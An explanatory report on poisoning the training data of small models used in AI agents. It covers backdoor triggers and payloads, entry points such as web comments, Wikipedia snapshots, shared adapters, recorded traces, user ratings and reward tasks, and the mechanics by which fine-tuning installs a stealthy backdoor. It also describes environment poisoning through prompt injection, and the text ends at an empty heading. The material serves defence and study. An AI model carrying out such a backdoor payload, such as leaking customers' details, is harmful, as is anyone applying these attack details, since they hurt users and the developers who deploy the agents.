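# Data and training-input poisoning of the small models inside AI agents

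## What are the small models inside AI agents, and what does it mean to poison one?

Data poisoning means planting or altering material that a model is trained on in order to change the model's behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. The early targets were mostly filters and classifiers. A poisoned spam filter lets spam through, but a poisoned AI agent can do more damage, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, because the software around the model carries out what the model writes.

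Many agents run partly or wholly on small language models. Developers download these models, fine-tune them on recorded agent sessions and connect them to tools. At each step, developers may use material that someone else made.

### What an agent is, and what small models do in one

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, web clicks or shell commands, and software carries them out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies co-wrote, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and planning workflows. The software gives the model an observation, such as a user's message, a web page or the result of the last tool call. The model writes the next action in a fixed format, and the software parses and runs it. The result goes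 into the next observation.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in terms of policies. A policy, written $\pi$, takes an observation $o$ and gives a probability for each action $a$ the agent could take. A trace is the sequence of pairs $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$ recorded during a run. Traces matter for poisoning because developers train agents on them.

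A small model is a language model with up to roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training), small enough to fine-tune and run on modest hardware. To keep their definition from dating as hardware improves, Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough there to serve one user's agent. In 2025, most models below ten billion parameters met that definition. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) sets the limit at 12 billion, with occasional exceptions up to 20 billion. Current examples include versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Granite 4.2 and Ministral 3, which were among the 13 models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters tested in *CapLite* (2026), a study of defences for small agents. Boisvert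 and colleagues ran their poisoning experiments on an earlier generation, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

The most obvious job for a small model is calling tools, which means picking the right function and filling in its arguments. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a 350-million-parameter model fine-tuned for this beat much larger general-purpose models. One reason it gives is "evaluation alignment", which presumably means that the training closely resembled the test, so the result is better evidence for narrow specialisation than for small models in general. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes a family of small models for industrial tool use, one of which is used in a data-analytics product, and reports that open-ended tasks and very long inputs remain hard for them.

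A router decides which specialised agent or model should get a request. In *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (2026), a simple linear classifier on top of text embeddings beat GPT-4o by roughly 30 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed and mistaken choices. A small fine-tuned language encoder did better still. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model far larger than either, was given no examples. It had not been trained on the particular catalogue of agents, and its general ability did not make up for that.

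Small models also extract data, turning an email or an invoice into fixed fields, and they check other models' tool calls before the software runs them. Others screen inputs for attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a screening model with 0.6 billion parameters and a typical response time of about 14 milliseconds. On one test set, the model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless items and missed 5% of harmful ones; on another, both rates were 13%. What an attacker could gain by corrupting a model depends largely on the model's job. For example, a poisoned screener could let an attack through without calling a tool itself.

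### The case for small models, and the trouble with it

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an agent makes, suit those calls better than large models do, and cost less. The calls are narrow, so a developer who puts a large general model into an agent has to write pages of prompt confining it to a small part of what it can do. Code then has to parse the output, which makes a model fine-tuned to one format safer than a general model that sometimes uses another. They say that serving a seven-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can add or repair a behaviour overnight.

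To switch an agent to small models, they propose logging its calls to the large model, removing personal data, grouping the calls into recurring tasks, choosing a small model for each task, fine-tuning it on the logs, and repeating the process as new data arrives. They estimate that small models could take over about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT (a simulated software company), 40% in Open Operator (workflow automation) and 70% in Cradle (which operates ordinary programs through screenshots). They based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent uses its model for, not on an experiment in which small models took over the calls.

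Belcak and colleagues most often hear the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task, because it understands language better in general. They reply that fine-tuning can make the small model reliable enough, and that agents break hard problems into pieces too simple for general understanding to matter much.

The second reply seems weaker than the first, since something has to break up the task. *PSE* (2026) separates tool use into planning, selection and execution, and measures what happens when a weaker model handles one of them. When the weaker model did the planning, the first-attempt success rate fell from 0.29 to 0.15, a relative drop of 48.3%. The relative drops were 20.7% for selection and 27.6% for execution. So a small model may do well on the pieces of a task and still be a poor choice for dividing it up. Belcak and colleagues,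 like Sharma and Mehta, allow for this by recommending mixed systems that use small models by default and a large one for difficult calls.

Agents in 2025 relied less on small models than either paper recommends. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use. Seventeen used closed models, and 14 did no tuning of weights. The teams said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time the agents saved, which greatly weakens the economic argument for small models. Fine-tuning also meant paying for retraining whenever the underlying model changed. Yet in the accompanying survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question. One interviewed team sent simple subtasks to smaller models, and another had fine-tuned an open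 model because its volume of work made a commercial one too expensive. The interviews and survey ended in November 2025, and the mix may well have shifted since.

Teams use small models when volume, speed or privacy rules give them a reason to run their own. A team that follows the recipe above must protect its logs, the downloaded model and the training run from poisoning. If it only wrote prompts for a closed model, it would have no fine-tuning set of its own to poison, though its supplier would.

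### How a small model gets its behaviour

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it more accurately predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts its weights to make those outputs more probable. For an agent, each example pairs an observation with the action that should follow it. If the dataset includes a harmful action as the desired output, training makes that action more probable too.

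Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers. A person or another model marks the better of two responses. The developer can train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. Alternatively, the developer can use a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the main model's weights directly from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning more broadly lets the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For agents, the score can come from a program that checks the outcome, such as whether the right order was cancelled.

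Few small teams update every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is a small number. Training touches only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with $r = 16$, that means about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The result, an adapter, is a small file that people can share separately from the model. QLoRA reduces the memory bill further by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

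The datasets can be small too. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) used about 1,700 examples to teach a fixed set of industrial tools to two models with roughly four billion parameters each. The tuned models outperformed an untuned baseline that had full tool descriptions in its prompt, even though their own prompts had none and were 94.7% shorter. Belcak and colleagues offer a rule of thumb of 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and Sharma and Mehta suggest 10,000 to 50,000 traces. One person could read 1,700 examples in a week or two, but carefully reading 100,000 is impractical.

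Often another model writes the training examples. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). For agents, Boisvert and colleagues describe developers running a capable teacher on websites or tools, recording its traces and fine-tuning a cheaper student on them. This replaces costly human demonstrations, but anything the teacher did during recording, including actions induced by a hostile web page, can become an example of correct behaviour.

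Suppose an online shop wants a customer service agent. It downloads an open model with seven billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 4,000 recorded sessions in which a larger teacher model handled orders, returns and address changes. The agent can look up an account, alter an order, issue a refund and send messages through an outside service. These numbers are realistic, because Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned models with three and seven billion parameters on about 4,000 samples from a simulated retail service desk.

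### Poison, trigger and payload

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. For agents, it helps to interpret "data" broadly as training inputs, meaning everything that shapes the weights: documents, example sessions, labels, preference ratings, rewards, and the environments in which a teacher records its sessions.

Researchers worry most about poisoning that plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger activates it. The trigger is some text or condition in the model's input, and the payload is the action or output the attacker wants. In the shop's case, the trigger might be an innocuous-looking detail in a product record, and the payload might be a call to the messaging tool that sends the customer's details to an address the attacker controls.

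Boisvert and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a policy with two cases. Let $\theta'$ be the weights after training and $t$ the trigger:

$$
\pi_{\theta'}(o) =
\begin{cases}
\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \quad \text{(trigger present)} \\
\pi^{*}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(trigger absent)}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the ordinary policy that does the user's task, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious one. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the shop's agent normally looks it up, but if the observation contains the trigger, the agent is likely to leak the customer's details and may also answer the question.

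The formula is an idealisation in two respects. First, the model contains no "if" statement that an auditor could search for. A single set of weights produces both behaviours, and the trigger only changes their probabilities, so the payload sometimes fails to appear when the trigger is present and can occasionally appear when it is absent. Second, the condition $t \in o$ suggests a fixed string, but triggers can be broader than that. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that published attacks have used long templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages. A search for odd phrases would miss many of these. The paper recommends thinking of triggers as a class of conditional patterns.

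Some attackers try to degrade a model across the board until it is useless, rather than plant a hidden behaviour in it. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. An early attack mixed long runs of ordinary words into spam, so that a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail. If someone did this to the shop, its agent would mishandle returns for everyone, and the shop would see the problem in its usual performance figures. Backdoors get most of the attention because they barely change those figures.

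Some cases fall in between. Targeted poisoning changes the model's response to a few chosen inputs, such as questions about one product, without a trigger. Li and colleagues also describe safety alignment drift, in which further fine-tuning shifts what a model refuses or permits over a wide range of inputs. A shop agent that had started to issue refunds slightly too readily would fit that description. It would still pass most task tests, and a search for a trigger would find nothing.

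### Three attacks that resemble poisoning

People use "poisoning" for several kinds of attacks on agents, which differ in what the attacker changes and how long the change lasts.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training inputs and, through them, the weights | As long as the weights stay in use, unless later training removes it |
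| Prompt injection | Text in the model's current input | While that text remains in the input |
| Memory poisoning | Entries the agent stores and retrieves later | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entries |
| Direct weight editing | The weights themselves, with no poisoned training set | As long as the weights stay in use, unless later training removes it |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. If the shop's agent opens a customer's message containing hidden instructions, it may follow them. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and the next customer gets a normal agent. A false entry in the agent's memory lasts longer. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats memory and retrieval poisoning as a separate class when the attack can't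 work without the stored entry. The shop could stop such an attack by wiping the memory and keeping the model, but this wouldn't remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is in the model's weights.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without a poisoned training dataset. Li and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that alters selected layers of a model using about 15 samples. In their own tests, though, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. Models backdoored by editing and by poisoned data look alike to whoever downloads the finished file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classes backdoored model files as lasting for the whole deployment and notes that they survive standard functional testing. They survive because functional tests rarely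 contain the trigger.

A prompt injection can turn into data poisoning. Suppose the shop's teacher model encounters an injected instruction while recording a session, and obeys it. An ordinary injection would end with the session, but this session joins the 4,000 that the student trains on, so the instruction becomes part of the student's weights. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need access to the shop's dataset to do it.

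### How researchers score an attack and a defence

Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model produces the payload. Definitions of success vary in strictness; Boisvert and colleagues, for example, count a success only when the agent performs the malicious action with the address the attacker chose. This rate is not enough on its own, because a model that leaked data in every session would also score 100%. It can be paired with the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger, or with task success rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. An attack is stealthy when attack success and task success are both high.

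These numbers are imprecise because the test sets are small. The retail benchmark that Boisvert and colleagues used has 115 test tasks, so each task is worth nearly a percentage point. On a single pass, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would commonly score four or five points above or below that by chance. Boisvert and colleagues ran three trials per experiment for this reason. A claim that poisoning "did not reduce task success" usually means that any reduction was too small for the test to detect.

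Poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Forty poisoned sessions among the shop's 4,000 make a poison rate of 1%, while the same forty in a set of 40,000 make a rate of 0.1%. The rate also depends on whether a study replaces clean items with poisoned ones or adds poisoned items to the clean set. Replacing 200 of 4,000 clean sessions gives a rate of 5%, while adding 200 to the 4,000 gives about 4.8%.

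A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The share of flagged items that are bad also depends on how rare the poison is. Suppose the shop runs its 4,000 sessions, forty of them poisoned, through a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 36 poisoned sessions and 198 harmless ones, so someone at the shop has 234 sessions to read, of which about 15% are poisoned. The detector misses the other four poisoned sessions, which stay in the training set.

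## Where can bad data get in?

The online shop in the example chose its 4,000 training sessions, but it had little control over most of what shaped its model. Another company pretrained the base model on text from millions of websites. A teacher model that the shop didn't build generated the sessions. Customers will rate the agent once it is running, and the shop may train the next version on those ratings. Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach: the training data, the weights, a sharing site where they can publish an adapter, or a commercial fine-tuning service that trains on whatever its customers upload. Most published attacks assume access to the training data.

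Researchers have measured the cost of some web attacks. The other costs below are rough judgements from what each attack involves.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Likely cost | Who would normally notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | A way to post on, edit or buy sites that crawlers visit | Tens of dollars up to a large automated commenting operation | Site moderators, perhaps |
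| Downloaded base models and adapters | An account on a sharing site | One fine-tuning run, plus the work of making the model useful | Probably nobody, if ordinary performance is good |
| Public datasets, bought or donated traces | A chance to publish, sell or give data | The cost of producing believable sessions | Anyone who reads samples before training |
| Pages and tools a teacher meets while recording | Control of some content the teacher sees | Often very little | Anyone who reads the traces |
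| User logs and ratings | An ordinary user account | Time, or a batch of automated accounts | An analyst who looks for odd rating patterns |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and rewards | A way to add tasks or change the scoring | A few hundred tasks | Anyone who reviews the tasks or the scoring code |
| Training shared among contributors | Membership of the group | One participant's computing | The operator, who sees updates but not data |

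### The open web

Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, so poison in it has a good chance of going unseen. But an attacker can't easily know which pages the corpus will include. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two situations in which an attacker could know this in advance.

Bad data can get in through datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions. Researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and, over six months, logged more than 800 downloads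 that they could have poisoned, though their server only returned an error message. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. This changed how the model classified a targeted image in 60% of cases.

Language models mostly train on stored copies of web pages, so this exact trick is less useful against them. The other attack targeted text from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but Wikipedia copied articles in a predictable order when making the official snapshots that developers train on. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers had removed it from the live site. Using only the public record of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles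 this way, ignoring bans and limits on rapid editing. Of 35 other languages they checked, 22 were more exposed than English.

The team searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already tried the domain attack, and found none. Six datasets later published cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes at all. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, presumably because most of the others had been resized or changed in other innocent ways. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying pages in a random order, or adding a delay in which trusted editors could clean each snapshot.

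Wikipedia is a tiny part of the problem, though. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at the comments under articles and blog posts. They broke an attacker's chance of success into three parts:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

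The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training sets, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they edited only the archived copies, replacing existing comments with poisoned text averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools that produced the Dolma 3 training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the basic quality rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of those passed a trained quality classifier, or about 5.5% overall. Multiplying the rates for comments, extraction and filtering gives an estimated 0.13% of crawled pages through which a poisoned comment could reach the training data.

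Citing earlier work, Graf and colleagues say that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If 0.13% of pages get through, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to reach 250. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages.

That estimate leaves out some obstacles. It treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a larger tally by the same researchers, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages raises the number of attempts above 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments, and the crawler would have to revisit the page after the attacker had posted. But most of the attempts are on pages without comments, which a program can skip almost instantly. If the extraction and filtering rates hold, the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which automated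 spam could easily do.

Advertisements failed as a route for bad data. Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on archived pages, because ads load separately from the page that a basic crawler stores. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in full, none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

They then tested whether this kind of poison changes a model by pretraining models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short passages that favoured one company over a rival. When these passages made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the difference shrank to under three points. Even a share of 0.001% moved the largest base model by 11 points, but in a training run of about 52 billion tokens, that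 share still amounts to about 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to place that many, compared with the 190,000 pages estimated for a possible backdoor.

The shop would be the least likely to notice any of this, because it only sees the finished model. A site owner might see a strange comment, and the base model's developer might catch a pattern.

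### Downloaded models and adapters

An attacker can reach small developers by publishing a model instead of planting bad data on the web. Li and colleagues describe attackers who release a backdoored adapter on a sharing site and wait for others to merge it into their models, which requires no access to anyone's training run. Training a small model is cheap, so most of the effort probably goes into making the adapter useful enough that people choose it. A backdoored base model could reach more people, because everyone who fine-tunes it starts from the same weights and some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

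Other people or services may handle the model before the shop gets it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a software security nonprofit, lists services that convert models between file formats and developers who merge adapters from several sources. The shop could choose a trustworthy base model and still get a backdoor from an adapter meant to improve the model's French.

A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware, which is a different problem from poisoning. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, allow code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Such code could steal passwords whatever the model's weights contain. Malware scanners can often find this code, and a format that stores only numbers cannot contain it. Neither measure helps against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of numbers that look as valid as the rest. Malware can also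 be a means of poisoning. OWASP warns that a malicious component in the development environment may alter the training data.

### Datasets and recorded sessions

Fine-tuning data gives an attacker much better odds than the web does. By the estimate above, fewer than one in 20 comments posted on a suitable page would reach the training set. A poisoned session in a dataset that the shop buys goes straight into the training set unless somebody checks. It is also mixed with only 4,000 other sessions, instead of billions of documents.

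To poison a public dataset, an attacker needs an account and data that people want. People who sell recorded sessions already have access, as do contractors who write or label them. Donated traces are perhaps the hardest to judge, because a volunteer may have good reasons to remove names and addresses, but removing them also removes most of what the shop could use to check where a session came from. Environment poisoning doesn't require the attacker to supply any data.

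In principle, the shop is well placed to notice bad data. It holds the data set, which is small, and a call that sends a customer's details to an unknown address looks wrong to anyone who reads that line. But it's possible that nobody at the shop will read it.

### Training spread over many contributors

Suppose several retailers want to train a shared service model without pooling their customers' records. They could use federated learning, in which a central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on private data and returns the change in weights, and the server combines the changes. In the simplest version it averages them:

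$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

Here $w$ is the current set of weights, $n$ is the number of participants and $\Delta_i$ is the change from participant $i$. With 100 participants, each has a 1% share in the result, but a single dishonest participant can cancel out the averaging by multiplying its change by 100. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each change, though an attacker might then sign up many times.

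OWASP counts the large network of clients in federated learning as an extra opening for poisoning, since some clients may be malicious. Federated learning also rules out the most obvious check, inspecting the training data, because the server by design never receives it. The server's operator has to look for poison in millions of small numerical changes to the model instead.

### User logs, ratings and rewards

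Many developers train their models on data collected after release. Logged conversations can supply new examples, a thumbs-up can mark a response as good, and a completed task can earn the model a reward. An attacker can use these routes with only a customer's access.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes logged items made up of the user's task, the model's response and the user's next message. The next message may contain a correction, such as "no, I meant the other order", which a developer can use for training. But one message may imply several changes that should apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. If the shop's customer writes "great, thanks" after an improper refund, the log will show a satisfied user.

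User feedback can introduce bad data even without an attacker. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. A developer who filtered that log for happy users would have kept the exchange as a good example. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, but seldom gave one to a clarifying question. Models trained to predict the ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions, and reproduced a flattery problem that OpenAI had already seen in ChatGPT. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

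A bad rating works differently from a bad document. When a developer fine-tunes on a session with input $x$ and output $y$, training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which directly makes that output more probable. DPO takes a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_{\text{now}} - G_{\text{start}}\,]\big), \qquad G = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

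where $G$ is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, $G_{\text{start}}$ is that gap before this training, $G_{\text{now}}$ is the current gap, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the responses counts. Suppose the poisoned response starts with a probability of 1% and the honest one with 10%. Training could leave the first alone and push the second down to 0.1%. The model would then favour the poisoned response ten to one, and would still write something else about 99% of the time.

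*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In those pairs, the preferred response gave an unrequested negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the preference, but it only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts. The paper suggests that the relative nature of DPO may be one reason.

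The attacker may also be unable to write the responses used for training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a user who can only write prompts and rate the model's responses. This user has to get the model to give the bad answer some of the time and then upvote it. If the model already gave that answer every time, the upvotes would change little. The researchers simulated logs of this feedback, mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model with KTO, a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes.

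The results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 65%. On open questions about the animal, the model went back to its old answer, and even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced the false one only 16% of the time. Getting the model to write insecure code was much easier, and the weakness appeared in 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ratings shift a model towards something it can already do more readily than they teach it something new. If so, agents are a worrying case, because the shop's agent can already issue refunds and an attacker would only have to make it more likely to do so.

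The same attack was far less effective with DPO, where the false answer appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open ones. The paper calls this comparable to the main result, which seems generous.

A corrupted rating can also be harder to detect. If someone swaps the labels on a pair of responses, the text stays the same, so a filter that checks only the text will miss the change. The corruption may instead be in the reward model that scores responses during training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a single meaningless token was enough to reverse the preferences of a backdoored reward model. A developer who used that reward model would train on wrong scores whenever the token triggered the backdoor.

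Bad data can also get in when developers replace the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the checking program untouched and added about 200 tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. They designed these tasks so that, when the trigger was present, the model tended to earn its reward only if it also complied with a harmful request. The dataset contained no harmful answers to those requests. The model produced them itself during training, and the program, which checked only the ordinary part of the task, scored them as correct.

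Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the success rate of harmful requests containing the trigger rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed close to those of cleanly trained models. The models produced harmful text, not tool calls, but agent developers use the same kind of training, with rewards for finished tasks. For example, a program that checks only that the agent cancelled the right order would miss anything else the agent did along the way.

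Nobody might notice an attack on ratings, since a successful one looks like rising customer satisfaction. A reviewer could spot the tasks that Guo and colleagues added, because the harmful requests are plainly visible. OWASP recommends treating feedback data and reward functions like other sensitive code, with restricted access, version history, and different people to write and approve changes.

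### What has happened outside laboratories

The best-documented campaigns are protests that their organisers announce. Poison Fountain, which came to public notice in January 2026, offers website owners an endless supply of faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers. Its stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The wider movement hopes that enough bad material will make future models too unreliable to use, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

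In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for this material. They found 564 distinct documents from three sources that people had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The rest came from crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. All three sources belonged to the tools' own developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked was absent from the archives. They also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by the developer of a third tarpit.

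Very little bad data has been found further along the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues searched two crawls in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, and found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. In a test of filters, a public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples the researchers examined by hand had defects. But that pipeline draws on code repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code there. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text survived, depending on the pipeline.

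The researchers trained no models on any of this data, so their work doesn't show whether it has harmed one. There is some reason to doubt that it has. Carlini and colleagues noted that large models handle random noise well but small amounts of carefully targeted poison badly. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, so they are probably closer to noise.

One protest did produce a visible result. Members of a Reddit group spread a false story that US Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summaries included the false claims that Vance had died and had fatally infected President Trump (Dellinger, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, 2026). The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The organisers could fairly call this a success, but the AI was summarising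 search results, so the episode is not evidence that the story had entered any model's weights. The false answer could disappear if the pages disappeared from the search results.

None of these cases involves a backdoor in a working agent. That is only weak reassurance, because protesters want attention, while someone who had poisoned a shop's agent to collect addresses would want to hide it.

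## How do poisoned training examples turn into harmful agent actions?

Fine-tuning on an example in which the agent leaks a customer's address makes the leak more likely, just as fine-tuning on a correct refund makes the refund more likely. For a backdoor, the attacker also needs the leak to depend on the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce this dependence without any change to the training program.

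### How fine-tuning installs a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss, which falls as the recorded actions become more probable. For a dataset with clean pairs of observations and actions $(o, a)$ and poisoned pairs $(o^\dagger, a^\dagger)$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,a)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \;-\! \sum_{(o^\dagger,a^\dagger)\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log \pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid o^\dagger)
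$$

The daggers are there for the reader. The training program has one list of examples and treats them all alike.

An action consists of many tokens, and the training program adds up the loss over them. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned coding agents, describes the usual practice of including only the tokens the agent writes in the loss. Web pages, tool results and user messages stay in the input, but training doesn't teach the model to produce them. So if the trigger is in a tool result, the model learns to react to it without learning to write it.

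A poisoned pair starts out with more influence than a clean one. The model gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a single example, training pushes up the score of the recorded action in proportion to

$$1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

If the model already gives a correct refund a probability of 90%, a training example of that refund pushes the model toward it with a strength proportional to 0.1. If the model would leak the customer's address one time in a thousand, an example of the leak gets a push proportional to 0.999, about ten times as strong. The push weakens as the model learns to leak the address. This is a simplification, because the pushes apply to each token separately and every example changes the same weights, but it helps explain why a few examples can matter in a large dataset.

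Poisoned examples that strongly affect training create a backdoor only if the model can tell them apart from clean ones. Suppose the shop's data contains forty leaks among 4,000 situations that the model can't tell apart. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the model would learn to leak about 1% of the time, in every kind of session. If instead the same trigger comes before each of the forty leaks and appears nowhere else, the loss is lowest when the model always leaks after the trigger and never without it.

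A model with only two adjustable numbers, $b$ and $w$, could learn this:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid o) = \sigma\big(b + w \cdot \mathbf{1}[t \in o]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as before, and $\mathbf{1}[t \in o]$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With $b = -7$ and $w = 12$, the probability of a leak is 0.09% without the trigger and 99.3% with it. Training on clean examples lowers $b$, while training on poisoned examples raises $b + w$. Both can happen at once, so performance on ordinary tasks doesn't have to drop.

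The model may learn the wrong cue, though. If all forty poisoned sessions involved a change of address, then a change of address would predict the leak nearly as well as the trigger does. An attacker can prevent this by including a clean twin of each poisoned example, identical except that it lacks the trigger and the payload. Syros and colleagues add such twins because they suspect the model would otherwise link the payload to tool results in general, which would expose the attack.

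### Poisoned sessions at a service desk and on the web

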